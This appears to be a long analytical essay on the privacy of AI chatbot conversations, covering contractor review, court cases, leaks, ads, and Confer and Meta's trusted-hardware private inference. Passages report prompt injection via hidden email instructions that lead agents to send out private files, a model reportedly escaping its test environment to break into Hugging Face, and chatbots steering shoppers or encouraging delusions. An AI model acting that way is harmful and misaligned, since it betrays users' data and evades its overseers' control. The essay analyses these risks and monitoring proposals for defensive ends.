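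The default setting matters a great deal because most people never open the settings page. Opting out later helps only with later chats, since a company can't easily remove one person's words from a model it has already trained. Human review exposes a conversation more directly than training does, because a model may learn a general habit from millions of chats and retain nothing recognisable from any of them.

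### The people who read chats

OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the answers, according to internal documents and prompts that Cox (2026) described in September in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*. Some contractors read whole conversations. Their work helps make ChatGPT less sycophantic and less likely to present itself as human, and both changes should reduce the harm it does to people who confide in it. One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing what they wrote.

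Contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI first runs a program called Privacy Filter to remove personal information, though the company acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) says that reviewers can also see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt, which sometimes shows earlier uses of the chatbot and roughly where the person lives. The privacy lost through these summaries may outweigh the protection from hiding usernames. Dash and colleagues found that some users' memories include health information, so a contractor checking an answer about a cover letter might learn of an illness that the letter never mentioned.

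Cox asked OpenAI where it had told users that people might read their chats. OpenAI did not answer before publication, and afterwards pointed to a help page. Google displays a notice in Gemini that humans review some saved chats. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human reviewers for users whose setting allows it, and says it removes account identifiers. Failing to tell users could be a legal problem for OpenAI in Europe. Constantin cites a September 2025 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union that a company must tell people, when it collects their data, who will receive it, even if the recipient can't identify them. She reports no case in which a court has applied that ruling to Project Lily.

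Le Fil IA's *OpenAI emploie des centaines de prestataires qui lisent vos conversations avec ChatGPT* (2026) notes that the setting that controls training on users' chats also controls whether contractors can review them, so users who know this can opt out. Separately, providers send some chats to people who check for misuse or danger.

Four contractors who reviewed chats for Meta told Business Insider in 2025 that the chats included users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses, and that unredacted personal data was more common there than on similar projects for other companies (Smith, 2025). Two had seen selfies that users had sent to the chatbot, according to *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies* (Shibu, 2025).

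None of these reports gives the chance that a reviewer will see a particular user's chat. If 500 people each read 200 messages a day, they would see 100,000 of ChatGPT's roughly 2.5 billion daily messages, or one in 25,000. Someone who sent ten messages a day would have about a one in seven chance of a reviewer reading at least one of them within a year. The real figure could be several times higher or lower, and only OpenAI can calculate it.

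### Warrants, subpoenas and privilege

Police can ask for a named person's chats, which the publishers could not do. In October 2025 Forbes reported the first known warrant demanding that OpenAI identify a user from his prompts. American agents were investigating the administrator of a child abuse site, who had told an undercover officer that he used ChatGPT and quoted two of his prompts. Both were harmless, and one was about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from *Star Trek*. The agents asked OpenAI whose account the prompts came from and what else that person had typed. The case shows that such a search is possible, but not that it helped, because the agents had already worked out who he was from other things he had told them.

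OpenAI's transparency report for the first half of 2025 lists 119 government requests for account information, 26 for the content of conversations and one emergency request. These numbers are small for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but they exclude subpoenas from private litigants, and one request can cover several accounts.

Investigators can sometimes get chatbot data without going to the provider. When federal prosecutors charged a man in October 2025 with starting the fire that became the Palisades fire in Los Angeles, they cited a picture of a burning city that he had made with ChatGPT. They said they had found it on his own devices, where stronger encryption on OpenAI's servers would not have protected it.

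In February 2026, in *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff rejected a defendant's argument that his chats with Claude were privileged, as letters to a lawyer would be. The defendant, who faced fraud charges, had used Claude to prepare documents about his defence and then sent them to his lawyers. Rakoff held that Claude is not a lawyer, and that the defendant could not reasonably expect confidentiality because Anthropic's privacy policy allows the company to collect chats and disclose them to the authorities. The defendant's lawyers also had not told him to use Claude.

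The same month, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan protected the ChatGPT material of a woman representing herself. He relied on the work-product rule, which shields a party's preparations for a lawsuit, and treated ChatGPT as a tool rather than a person she had disclosed something to. The rulings concern different facts, and neither binds other courts. Someone who asks an assistant whether they have committed a crime would be unwise to rely on the Michigan ruling.

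While fighting the preservation order in June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a legal "AI privilege" and said that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. He repeated the point on a podcast in July, saying that people tell ChatGPT the most personal things in their lives and that a court could make OpenAI produce those conversations. Altman agrees with Marlinspike that people confide intimate things in chatbots. But a privilege would keep chats from courts while leaving OpenAI free to store them, train on them and show them to contractors. Doctors and lawyers owe their clients confidentiality in return for the privilege, and Altman's proposal would be more persuasive if it included a similar duty for AI providers.

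### Conversations that became public

Most of the known leaks began with a badly designed feature or a careless setting. In March 2023 a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats, and OpenAI took the service offline to fix it. In the summer of 2025 thousands of ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google's search results. Users had created links to share them and ticked a box to make them discoverable, often, it seems, without understanding what that meant. OpenAI withdrew the option, but a researcher had already copied nearly 100,000 of the conversations. Weeks later Forbes found that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok's users had pressed a share button that did not warn them their conversations could become searchable.

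In early 2026, 404 Media reported that the makers of Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes users' questions to other companies' models, had left its database open. A security researcher found that he could read some 300 million messages from more than 25 million people, including questions about suicide. Encryption might have protected these messages, though it doesn't help someone who publishes a chat by mistake. Users who trusted OpenAI or Google with their chats may not have noticed that another company was keeping a copy. The researcher reported the flaw and the app's makers fixed it. There is no public evidence that anyone with malicious intent accessed the messages first.

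The large providers have fared better with break-ins. In October 2026, researchers at the security start-up Cathedral used AI agents to enter Anthropic's business systems through another company's software. eSecurity Planet reported that the intrusion exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no conversations. This is somewhat reassuring about how Anthropic separates its systems, but it doesn't show whether the chats would be safe from an attacker who was after them and had more time.

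### Advertising

When Marlinspike warned in December 2025 that advertising was coming to AI assistants, it had partly arrived. Meta had announced in October that it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram, and it began doing so on 16 December. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking may later see ads for boots. Users could avoid this only by not using the AI. Meta initially excluded the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. It promised not to target ads using conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation, ethnic origin or trade union membership.

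OpenAI announced ads for ChatGPT in January 2026 and began testing them in February with American adults on the free and cheapest paid plans. A labelled ad appears below the answer. OpenAI chooses it based on the topic of the conversation and, if the user leaves personalisation on, past chats and memories. OpenAI said advertisers would receive only totals, such as how many people had clicked. It also said ads would not influence answers or appear near sensitive topics such as health or politics. Anthropic promised in February to keep Claude free of ads.

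Marlinspike's forecast soon proved right about the direction, though by December it was not a bold one. Both companies sell advertisers the chance to reach people selected partly from their chats, but neither has announced anything like the bribed therapist. Their exclusions would cover the bus driver's dizzy spells, but Meta's list does not include money worries. If she also asked Meta's assistant how to manage a mortgage on one wage, the announced rules would not stop Meta from using that question to show her a lender's ad on Instagram.

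Almost every safeguard that OpenAI and Meta attach to ordinary chats is contractual. An outsider can't easily check whether a company keeps such rules, and the company can rewrite them. Theodore Christakis, who studied how providers use chat data in *You Trust Your Chatbot with Everything: Should You?*, uses the term "Sealed Mode" for a design in which the provider cannot read the chat. Cross-Border Data Forum's *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* describes that protection as architectural rather than contractual, and counts Meta's Incognito Chat, announced in May 2026, as an example.

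### Whether chats fare worse than email and searches

These cases show that outsiders do obtain chats, by several routes. They are a poor guide to how often this happens, because journalists find the striking cases and quiet misuse inside a company might never become public. They also can't show that chats are more exposed than older records. The available numbers are weak evidence of the opposite. Google has reported more than 200,000 government requests for user data in a single half-year, across all its services, while OpenAI reported 146 in early 2025. But police have had two decades to get used to asking Google, and much less time to think of asking OpenAI. A fair comparison would need the number of people affected per million users for each kind of record, including people whose chats only a contractor saw, and no provider publishes that.

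## The comparison with encrypted messaging

Marlinspike hopes Confer will do for AI chat what Signal did for messaging. Before Signal, people who wanted private messages used tools such as PGP, a 1991 email encryption program that required users to create and exchange keys themselves, a process Goodin calls cumbersome. Signal handled the keys in the background, so using it felt like sending any other text. WhatsApp began adopting Signal's protocol in 2014 and finished in April 2016. More than a billion people, many of whom had probably never heard of Signal, got end-to-end encryption without doing anything.

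WhatsApp gave up little by adopting end-to-end encryption. Its servers only had to relay messages, which they could do as easily with encrypted text as with readable text. WhatsApp showed no ads at the time, so it lost no income when it could no longer read what people wrote. An AI provider, by contrast, has to read each message, and may also want to use it to train a model or choose an ad.

### How Confer moves the endpoint

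A WhatsApp message between two people is readable only on their own devices. The best language models are too large to run on a phone, so one end of an AI conversation has to be in a data centre. Confer therefore runs the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a computer that the hardware isolates so that the machine's operator can't see what runs inside it.

Suppose the bus driver asks Confer about her dizzy spells. She signs in with a passkey, a secret on her phone that she unlocks with her fingerprint, face or PIN. The app derives an encryption key from the passkey and scrambles her chat history with that key. Confer stores the scrambled copy, but the key stays on her devices.

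Before sending her question, the app uses remote attestation to check which software the server is running. A chip in the server computes a short fingerprint of that software, which would change if anyone altered a single line, and signs it with a key that only a genuine chip should have. The app checks the fingerprint against a public log of Confer's releases, so Confer can't run a special version for her without leaving a trace.

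The fingerprint alone doesn't show what the software does. Confer publishes the source code and makes its builds reproducible, so anyone who compiles the code gets an identical fingerprint. An outside expert can then confirm that the code they have read is the code on the server. Once the check succeeds, the app encrypts the driver's question with a key shared only with the TEE. The model processes the question inside the TEE, which sends back an encrypted answer.

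She still has to trust the chip makers, because a flaw in the chip or a stolen signing key could make a fake environment look real. She has to trust the published software, or at least trust that somebody competent has read it, since attestation would verify a program even if it had a serious bug. She also has to trust her own phone. Confer can't protect her chats from malware, a husband who knows her PIN, or police who seize and unlock the phone.

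Cryptographers and lawyers disagree about whether to call this end-to-end encryption. In *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, Theodore Christakis and Peter Swire describe Meta's similar system as the closest functional equivalent for a service that needs a server to do the computing, but they prefer the term "operator-blind processing". *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024), by Mallory Knodel and colleagues, recommends that AI features in encrypted messaging apps process messages on the user's own device whenever possible. If the processing has to happen elsewhere, the paper recommends that no third party be able to see the content and that the system use it only to fulfil that user's request. Confer's design aims to meet both conditions, but it relies on the server's hardware, while Signal relies on mathematics and the two users' phones.

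### Weaknesses in the hardware

Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) found that running a model inside a TEE added negligible delay once the model was reasonably large. Security is harder to establish, and the most detailed public evidence comes from Private Processing, the system Meta built to run AI features in WhatsApp. Meta paid two security firms to examine it, and heise online's *Writing Help* counts 49 vulnerabilities in their reports.

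One of the firms, Trail of Bits, found 28 flaws, eight of them serious, according to its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). In one case, the server loaded some settings after the chip had taken its fingerprint. A malicious insider at Meta could have used those settings to run other code, and the user's phone would still have accepted the server as genuine. In another, an attacker who broke into a TEE once could have reused its proof of identity indefinitely. Meta fixed the serious flaws before launch and left eight minor ones unfixed, giving its reasons for each. Trail of Bits concluded that the flaws lay in how Meta had used the technology rather than in the idea itself, and that other companies were likely to make the same mistakes.

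Some weaknesses are in the chips. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from this kind of hardware, sometimes by attaching equipment to a server's memory. AMD, which makes the processors Meta uses, does not intend its protection to stop certain attacks that infer secrets from a chip's behaviour. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), as updated in October 2026, acknowledges that the Nvidia chips in its design do not encrypt their own memory. They also do not encrypt the links between them when several work together. To protect those links, Meta relies partly on their speed and on the fact that nobody yet sells equipment to tap them.

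Physical attacks are a problem for this approach because the party users most want to keep out, the provider or a cloud company it hires, owns the building and has the best access to the machines. Meta tries to limit this danger by routing requests through an outside company, Fastly, so that an insider can't tell which server is handling a particular person's chat. An attacker would have to compromise much of the system to be reasonably sure of getting that chat.

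For most people, even an imperfect TEE would be a large improvement over plaintext storage. A contractor assigned to review chats can read plaintext ones as routine work, whereas reading a chat inside a TEE takes a skilled attacker and probably a crime. The protection is less certain against a government agency with a strong interest in one person. The Next Web noted in *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp* that no court had yet tested how the system would stand up to a subpoena.

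The audits could let an outsider verify that nobody at Meta was reading a conversation, but not whether Meta had told the assistant to favour certain products. Meta lets eligible researchers inspect the software but keeps its models and its standing instructions to them private. The public log shows when these change, but not their contents. Salvi and colleagues found that a chatbot instructed to favour certain products could steer most shoppers without any stored data about them.

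### Meta's Incognito Chat

In March 2026 Marlinspike announced a collaboration between Confer and Meta that looked like a repeat of his work with WhatsApp, but Meta had already designed its own system for private AI processing. Meta described that system, Private Processing, in *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), eight months before Confer launched, and Apple had announced a similar one, Private Cloud Compute, in June 2024. On 13 May 2026 Meta launched Incognito Chat, a mode of its AI assistant whose conversations even Meta can't read. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) attributes the mode to Private Processing and doesn't mention Confer, though Confer may have contributed something since March.

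In WIRED's *WhatsApp Adds Meta AI Chats That Are Built to Be Fully Private*, Matthew Green, who advised Meta on Private Processing, said he was confident that the new mode would "do the job" for someone who wanted to talk to an AI without anyone else, including Meta, seeing the conversation. He has also warned that any secure cloud service of this kind becomes a very valuable target. Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, compared the mode to "a giant phone for AI" whose passcode Meta does not have.

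| | WhatsApp message to a friend | Confer | Meta's Incognito Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is readable | The two people's devices | The user's device and a TEE | The user's device and a TEE |
| Chat history | On the devices | Stored by Confer, under the user's key | Disappears when the user leaves the chat |
| How users get it | Automatically | By switching to a new service | By choosing a special mode |
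| Another person who can report abuse | The friend | Nobody | Nobody |

Marlinspike's comparison is weakest in the row on how users get it. WhatsApp's encryption reached everyone because nobody had to choose it. Incognito Chat is optional, handles only text, and doesn't keep the conversation after the user closes it, so someone who wants help with a long illness or a court case would have to start again each time. Confer keeps an encrypted history, which suggests that private chats don't have to be erased for technical reasons, and Cathcart told WIRED that WhatsApp might later let people keep theirs.

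On 8 May, five days before the launch, Meta had removed end-to-end encryption from Instagram's direct messages. It had offered encryption as an option since 2021 and had promised for years to make it the default. Meta said it did so because very few people had turned encryption on, and it told anyone who wanted it to use WhatsApp. According to Christakis and Swire, some outside analysts suspected that the real reason was pressure from police and child-safety organisations, which had warned that encryption would hide child abuse.

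Either explanation would put Incognito Chat at risk. If Meta drops privacy features that few people choose, an optional mode with no memory is an obvious candidate for removal. If Meta was responding to outside pressure, the same organisations could press it about its assistant. WhatsApp's encryption has survived such pressure for a decade, but billions of people would now notice if Meta removed it.

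Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said his AI lab was the first to deliver private AI. Confer had been doing so for five months, though on a far smaller scale. The other large providers have shown interest without changing their main products. In 2025, while fighting the order to keep deleted chats, OpenAI said its "long-term roadmap" included encrypting ChatGPT messages so that even OpenAI couldn't read them, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* examines how trusted hardware could protect users' data and the model. Protecting the model may give AI companies their own reason to adopt the technology, since having one stolen would be costly.

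Google supplies some of the secure computing behind Apple's new version of Siri, so it has much of the necessary technology. In May 2026, however, The Next Web reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all stored chats by default. Several providers offer "incognito" or "temporary" modes, but these usually hide a chat from the user's history rather than from the company. Marlinspike's remark to Cowen in October that Claude and ChatGPT are not private services suggests that little had changed by then.

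The providers' reluctance is partly commercial. A company that can't read chats loses a source of training data and a way to target ads. Meta has public posts on Facebook and Instagram to train on, and a large advertising business that doesn't depend on its assistant. OpenAI began selling ads in ChatGPT only this year, and would give up more than Meta. *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat*, a commentary on the launch, argues that Meta was right to accept weaker ad targeting and the loss of human safety review.

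### When the assistant starts to act

Green had endorsed Incognito Chat, but a month later, in June 2026, he responded to Apple's announcement of the new Siri with Cryptography Engineering's *Apple's Siri AI, or more shouting into the void about private agents* (2026). He argued that private inference protects very little once an assistant does things on a person's behalf. Inference is the step in which a model reads a prompt and produces a response, and it is the only step a TEE covers.

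His example is a business dinner for six. To arrange it, the assistant reads the user's messages and learns who is free and who has an allergy. It may also learn that one guest is having an affair. The assistant can do all of this safely inside a TEE, but then it has to search for a restaurant. If it sends a search engine thirty facts about the guests, those facts leave the TEE even though nobody has broken the encryption. Privacy then depends on how much the assistant sends. A company that designs the assistant and also runs the search engine has a financial reason to make it send more.

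Attackers are another danger, because an assistant that reads incoming email also reads the email they send. A message can contain hidden instructions to send private files somewhere, and Green writes that even leading models still follow such instructions fairly often. The software developer Simon Willison calls the combination that makes this attack possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out. Green also points out that a government could order a company to make its assistant report suspected crimes, which might take little more than a change to the assistant's instructions.

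A reader commented on the post that, according to what Apple had told the press, Siri's new assistant would have no access to the public internet and would use Apple's own index of the web. That would prevent the most obvious leak, though the reader wasn't sure how Siri could then book a table. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, shares Green's general worry. Constantin (2026) reports in *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'* that she called AI agents such as Microsoft's Copilot a backdoor to private data.

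Green's argument doesn't undermine Confer's basic promise, since someone who only wants to talk through a fear doesn't need the assistant to contact anyone. But providers are moving quickly towards assistants that book, buy and write to people. The comparison with messaging doesn't hold for those assistants, because Signal never had to act on a message after delivering it.

### The public-safety objection

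A provider that can't read chats can't notice that a user is planning a murder or is about to commit suicide. Police and child-safety groups have long made a similar argument against encrypted messaging, but it is stronger for AI chat. The recipient of a threatening WhatsApp message can take it to the police, while a threat typed to an assistant may have no human reader outside the company. An AI company's product also writes half of every chat, whereas WhatsApp only carries what its users write. Encryption would prevent the company from seeing what its product had told a vulnerable person.

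The best-known case is the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's account for violent content the previous June, and the company had banned it. Staff considered telling the Canadian police, but decided the chats didn't show a credible and imminent threat. Families of victims sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in California in April.

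If the service had been encrypted, OpenAI's staff would have had no flag to consider, and the families would have had no decision to challenge. The case is still weak evidence that monitoring saves lives, because the monitoring raised a flag and nobody called the police. It may be better evidence for a clear duty to report. No provider has published figures showing how many attacks or suicides its monitoring has prevented, and successes would be hard to count because there is little to measure when an attack doesn't happen.

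Encryption could also help protect AI companies when their users sue them. Christakis and Swire point out that many of the lawsuits against AI providers depend on what the company knew. The more carefully a provider watches for danger, the more evidence it creates against itself, so a provider that can't read chats is less exposed. Plaintiffs could still argue that it should have known its product was dangerous. They could also use chats saved on a user's own device, but Incognito Chat deletes those by default.

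In October 2026 eight American states sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. According to Tech Policy Press, the states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has built strong protections for young people. The suits matter for Marlinspike's answer to the objection because most of the allegations are about what ChatGPT said, rather than a failure to report what users said.

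### Watching the models instead

Marlinspike told Cowen that AI companies are building "a machinery of mass surveillance" larger and more efficient than any before it. As Constantin reports, he described a system that scores everything users do for "badness" and sends the worst of it to human reviewers. He would monitor the models instead of the users. Laboratories would train narrow models to spot one kind of bad behaviour each, and use them to check the general models. Cowen mentioned an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and asked whether using AI to watch AI really counts. Marlinspike said it does.

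The scale he describes is plausible. At ChatGPT's volume of messages, a filter that wrongly flagged one in 100,000 would produce about 25,000 false alarms a day. Someone would have to read those chats, or the company would have to act on them unread. But his term covers very different things. A program that scores a message and discards the result does much less harm than a contractor who reads it, and a contractor reading it does less harm than a police visit.

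His proposal fits the Hugging Face incident well, because the danger came from the model. It would also address much of what the states allege. A company could use a narrow model that detects encouragement of suicide to test an assistant before release, and retrain the assistant if it failed. This would help every user, including those whose chats no reviewer would have read.

Some bad behaviour may appear only in real use, however, such as an assistant gradually coming to agree with someone's delusion over several weeks. To catch that, the narrow models would have to run on real conversations. They could do so inside the TEE, where Meta already runs safety classifiers. Christakis and Swire explain that these classifiers can make the assistant refuse a request, while the assistant's training leads it to suggest expert help to someone who mentions suicide. The system can also temporarily block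 a person who keeps trying to get around the rules. Meta doesn't learn about any of this unless the user reports the chat.

Monitoring the models' behaviour would not catch a dangerous person who gets a good answer. Suppose a man tells his assistant that he intends to shoot his former colleagues, and it refuses to help and urges him to call a crisis line. The check would find no fault with the model, and nobody else would know about the plan. The same is true of a user who has decided to die and ignores the assistant's advice, or a fraudster who spreads harmless-looking requests over fifty accounts. Human review might catch some of these people, but probably not the careful ones, who could use a model on their own computer.

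A provider could build a trusted execution environment (TEE) that sent an alert in extreme cases. If the alert went to someone the user had chosen, such as a sister, it might help people in a suicidal crisis without revealing anything to the company, but a man planning an attack would be unlikely to sign up. Alerts to the police would cover him too, but they would create a channel that governments could expand, and users would no longer have the assurance that nobody else can learn what they type.
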